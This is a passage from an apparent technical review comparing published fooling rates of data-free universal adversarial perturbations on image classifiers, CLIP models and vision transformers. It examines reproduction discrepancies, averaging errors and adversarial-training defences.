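| PSP-UAP | 2025 | Excite the convolutional layers | Crops of noise and the pattern | 1,000 ImageNet training images, for tuning | 96.3 | 85.7 |

Among the methods that optimise without real photographs, the best rate on VGG-16 rises from 47% in 2017 to 96% in 2025, and on ResNet-152 from 61% in 2018 to 86%. These gains are too large to be an accident of measurement, but smaller differences between rows are much less reliable.

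### Two sets of results for GD-UAP

The clearest warning comes from GD-UAP. Liu and colleagues reran it in 2023 as a baseline for TRM-UAP and got very different rates from those of Mopuri and colleagues:

| Network | Original, range prior | 2023 rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (original) or AlexNet (rerun) | 87.02 | 85.24 | −1.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 71.44 | 45.87 | −25.6 |
| VGG-16 | 63.08 | 90.01 | +26.9 |
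| VGG-19 | 64.67 | 87.34 | +22.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3 | 45.96 | +8.7 |

Lee and colleagues' 2025 table lists the same five rerun rates, so it is not a second measurement. Chance can't explain the differences, because the standard deviation of the white-box rate over five runs of TRM-UAP on these networks was at most 0.35 percentage points.

How much TRM-UAP appears to improve on GD-UAP depends on whether the baseline is GD-UAP's original fooling rate or the rate from the rerun. On VGG-16, TRM-UAP leads by 31 points over the original rate and by 4 over the rerun. On GoogLeNet, it leads by 14 points over the original rate and by 39 over the rerun.

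Only part of the cause is documented. Liu and colleagues say that GD-UAP's original experiments used a different set-up, so they reproduced the method in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, and matched the set-up to TRM-UAP's. They don't list what they changed. If the rerun also replaced GD-UAP's own noise with TRM-UAP's jigsaw images, the better background would help to explain the gains on the VGG networks. But the rerun did far worse on GoogLeNet, the network that jigsaws had helped most when Zhang and colleagues tested them with the cosine loss.

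The choice of layers may also differ. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, Mopuri and colleagues excited only the final outputs of the Inception modules or residual blocks, together with the convolutional layers outside them. Liu and colleagues describe GD-UAP as exciting all convolutional layers. A rerun based on this description would excite different parts of those two networks but the same parts of VGG. However, Mopuri and colleagues found similar fooling rates with both choices.

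Differences in network weights or preprocessing could explain why the published results differ, but there is no direct evidence for either. Two networks with the same design and name can have different weights, and Kühne and Tödtli had already suggested that unspecified weights might explain their trouble reproducing the DeepFool-based results. A mistake in rescaling the pixels would also rescale the perturbation. Running the original code on the PyTorch weights would separate some of these causes, but neither paper includes that test.

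Retuning may also affect the comparison. Mopuri and colleagues used the same settings for every network, while Liu and colleagues chose three settings for each network when they tested TRM-UAP. Liu and colleagues describe their rerun of GD-UAP only as their best effort.

Liu and colleagues also print the wrong average for the rerun. They give 64.65%, but their five rates average 70.88%, the figure Lee and colleagues print. The original five rates average 64.70%, so the wrong average may be left over from an earlier version of the table.

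### PD-UA and other mixed rows

The two rates for PD-UA on VGG-16 both come from the original paper by Liu and colleagues, which reports 53.09% without noise and 70.69% with it. The PD-UA row that Lee and colleagues print mixes results from the two versions. The same row already appears in the TRM-UAP paper, and the results were probably mixed because the original paper has no noise result for GoogLeNet. The mixture favours PD-UA on the VGG networks but lowers its rate on ResNet-152 by 7 points.

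The baselines in the PD-UA paper also seem to mix copied results with new ones, although its researchers state that they reproduced all of them. Their rates for GD-UAP without noise match the original to two decimal places on VGG-F, VGG-16 and VGG-19, while their GoogLeNet rate is 7 points lower. Fresh runs are unlikely to match exactly on three networks, since the starting pattern is random.

A smaller error affects the results reported for the DeepFool-based algorithm. Its fooling rate on VGG-19 is 77.8% in its own paper but 80.8% in the comparison tables of the GD-UAP and PD-UA papers.

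Results labelled "data-free" may also come from different kinds of input. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Huang, Guo and colleagues introduced TSC-UAP, which optimises one small tile and repeats it across the image. They also reimplemented the cosine-loss method and called it data-free. Their version fooled ResNet-152 on 84.3% of images, compared with 65.4% for the original with jigsaws. They probably used real images for their version. The paper doesn't name the input for this test, but the default is 1,000 ImageNet training photographs, and the AlexNet rate of 96.6% is almost exactly what the original method reached with photographs and 5.5 points above its rate with jigsaws.

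The final ranking puts TSC-UAP, which used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, at 95.2% and TRM-UAP, which used none in its optimisation, at 86.4%. The gap reflects the value of the photographs as well as the merits of the two methods. TSC-UAP's result is also favoured by being the best of several tile sizes, apparently chosen on the test images. Tiling itself seems to help, because dividing the image into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 tiles beat the untiled pattern on all four networks in the main white-box test.

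### Targeted patterns in untargeted tables

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 method has an average fooling rate across five networks of 92.9% with ImageNet photographs and 86.1% with COCO photographs. Replacing the training images therefore seems to lower the rate by about 7 points.

Most of that gap arises because the ImageNet row contains untargeted patterns, while the COCO row contains patterns aimed at eight chosen labels, with every change of label counted as a success. When the researchers used ImageNet photographs to compute patterns for the same eight labels, the average was 86.5%, so changing the photographs lowered the average by less than half a point.

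Fooling rates can also hide the failure of a targeted attack, because they count any change of label as a success. One of the tiled patterns that Huang and colleagues aimed at "golf ball" changed VGG-19's label on 75.0% of images but produced "golf ball" on only 0.2%.

### Averages and missing networks

Lee and colleagues include the source network in their transfer averages, which raises them. Leaving it out gives the following rates, in per cent, averaged over all five source networks:

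| Method | Source network included | Source network left out |
|---|---|---|
| PSP-UAP | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| SGA-UAP | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| TRM-UAP | 65.3 | 60.0 |
| AT-UAP, data-free | 65.0 | 59.3 |

The order stays the same, and PSP-UAP's lead over SGA-UAP grows from 4 points to 6.5. It is unclear whether the rows of TRM-UAP's transfer table are sources or targets, but this does not affect these overall averages, because they include every pair in both directions.

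Even the second column may overstate how well the patterns fool unfamiliar networks, because VGG-16 and VGG-19 have very similar architectures. PSP-UAP's VGG-16 pattern fools the other four networks on 70.5% of images on average, but the average falls to 63.1% when VGG-19 is excluded.

Missing networks can also distort white-box averages. Fast Feature Fool has no result for ResNet-152, usually one of the hardest networks to fool without photographs. Leaving ResNet-152 out of GD-UAP's original range-prior average would raise that average from 64.7% to 71.6%. Comparisons are therefore most reliable when one group ran both methods on the same networks, with the same input and comparable tuning.

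### Vision transformers

A more basic limit is that every network in the main table is convolutional. PSP-UAP worked on the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B but not on the vision transformer DeiT3. The full results by Lee and colleagues also show how the patterns transfer. These are the fooling rates, in per cent, with the average over the five older networks in the last column:

| Method and source | On ConvNeXt-B | On DeiT3 | On the older five |
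|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP from ConvNeXt-B | 40.7 | 10.1 | 34.7 |
| PSP-UAP from ConvNeXt-B | 86.6 | 13.9 | 59.5 |
| TRM-UAP from DeiT3 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 36.0 |
| PSP-UAP from DeiT3 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 43.1 |

ConvNeXt-B dates from the same year as DeiT3, so age alone doesn't explain the failure on DeiT3. The patterns computed on DeiT3 hardly affect DeiT3 itself but fool the older convolutional networks on 36% to 43% of images.

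*FG-UAP* (2022) shows the same asymmetry. It tested patterns from AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on three sizes of an earlier DeiT model. The patterns fooled the smallest on 25% to 32% of images and the largest on only 14% to 15%. No transferred pattern in that study fooled a transformer on more than 36.8% of images, even when the source was a similar transformer. But patterns computed on transformers transferred well to convolutional networks, especially AlexNet and the VGGs.

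*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that universal perturbations had success rates of around 90% against both transformers and convolutional networks in white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's weights. The transformers were clearly more robust only against perturbations computed on other networks. The study's third design, MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches without convolutions or attention, was the most vulnerable, with success rates above 95% even for transferred perturbations.

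White-box results on transformers also depend heavily on the method. Huang and colleagues fooled ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, on 21.4% of images with an untiled pattern and on 76.8% with a pattern made of 2 × 2 tiles. Their patterns from convolutional networks fooled the same transformer on only 10% to 24% of images.

These results suggest two separate problems for data-free attacks. Patterns transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, whether or not the attacker has photographs. Computing a pattern directly on a transformer can work well, but the activation losses of TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP failed when used this way on DeiT3. Lee and colleagues leave designing a method for transformers to future work. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a transformer for 3D vision, still describes weak performance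 on vision transformers as a limitation of patterns designed for convolutional networks.

### CLIP models

Huang and colleagues also used GD-UAP and TRM-UAP as baselines for X-Transfer, their attack on CLIP. They took the best result from several configurations of each baseline, and X-Transfer still beat both by a wide margin. Its perturbations worked on CLIP models and on larger systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

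X-Transfer had far more to work with, because it uses ImageNet photographs and a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP image encoders, the parts of the models that process pictures. At each step it attacks only the few encoders with the highest scores,

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is a running average of how similar encoder $i$'s outputs are with and without the pattern, so it is high for encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled. $n_i$ is the number of times the method has chosen encoder $i$, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. The second term is larger for encoders that the method has seldom chosen. With the pool of 64, the method attacks 16 encoders per step.

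Comparing X-Transfer with the data-free methods can't isolate the effect of training on photographs, because X-Transfer also uses a different loss and a different number of source models. Larger pools of source models gave better transfer. Even the smallest pool is half vision transformers and half convolutional networks, so the perturbation has to work on both kinds.

### Networks trained to resist universal perturbations

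In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues called adversarial training the only defence that strong white-box attacks had not broken. Its main drawback is that it slows training. If computing an attack takes $N$ steps, repeating it for every batch can make training $N+1$ times slower. Shared adversarial training keeps much of this slowdown, because it computes each new pattern in several steps, for a group of images at a time. Universal adversarial training avoids most of it by taking a single step per batch. Class-wise training builds on the universal method and uses a separate pattern for each class, because a single pattern harms some classes more than others. According to the survey, this greatly improves robustness and makes it more even across classes.

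Results for these defences are hard to compare with those in the attack tables, because they are given as accuracy rather than as the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. AlexNet with universal adversarial training had 49.5% accuracy on clean images and 42.0% under attack. The attack must have changed the predicted label for at least 7.5% of images, but the fooling rate could be much higher, since a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy.

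The survey mentions no test of data-free patterns against any of the three defences. Such patterns would probably do less damage than attacks that use photographs, because they are usually weaker in white-box tests, but this isn't certain, because the Perturbation Rectifying Network resisted DeepFool-based patterns much better than those from GD-UAP.

The closest test is by Lee and colleagues, who tried patterns from ResNet-152 on two networks with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network partly on single-image attacks computed from other networks. TRM-UAP fooled the first, an Inception-v3, on 17.0% of images and the second on 11.5%. PSP-UAP fooled them on 19.8% and 13.1%. The defence probably helps, because a PSP-UAP pattern from ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on 42.3% of images, although the two PSP-UAP patterns came from different source networks. All these rates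 are for transferred patterns, so they don't show how well the defended networks would resist a data-free attack by someone who has their weights.
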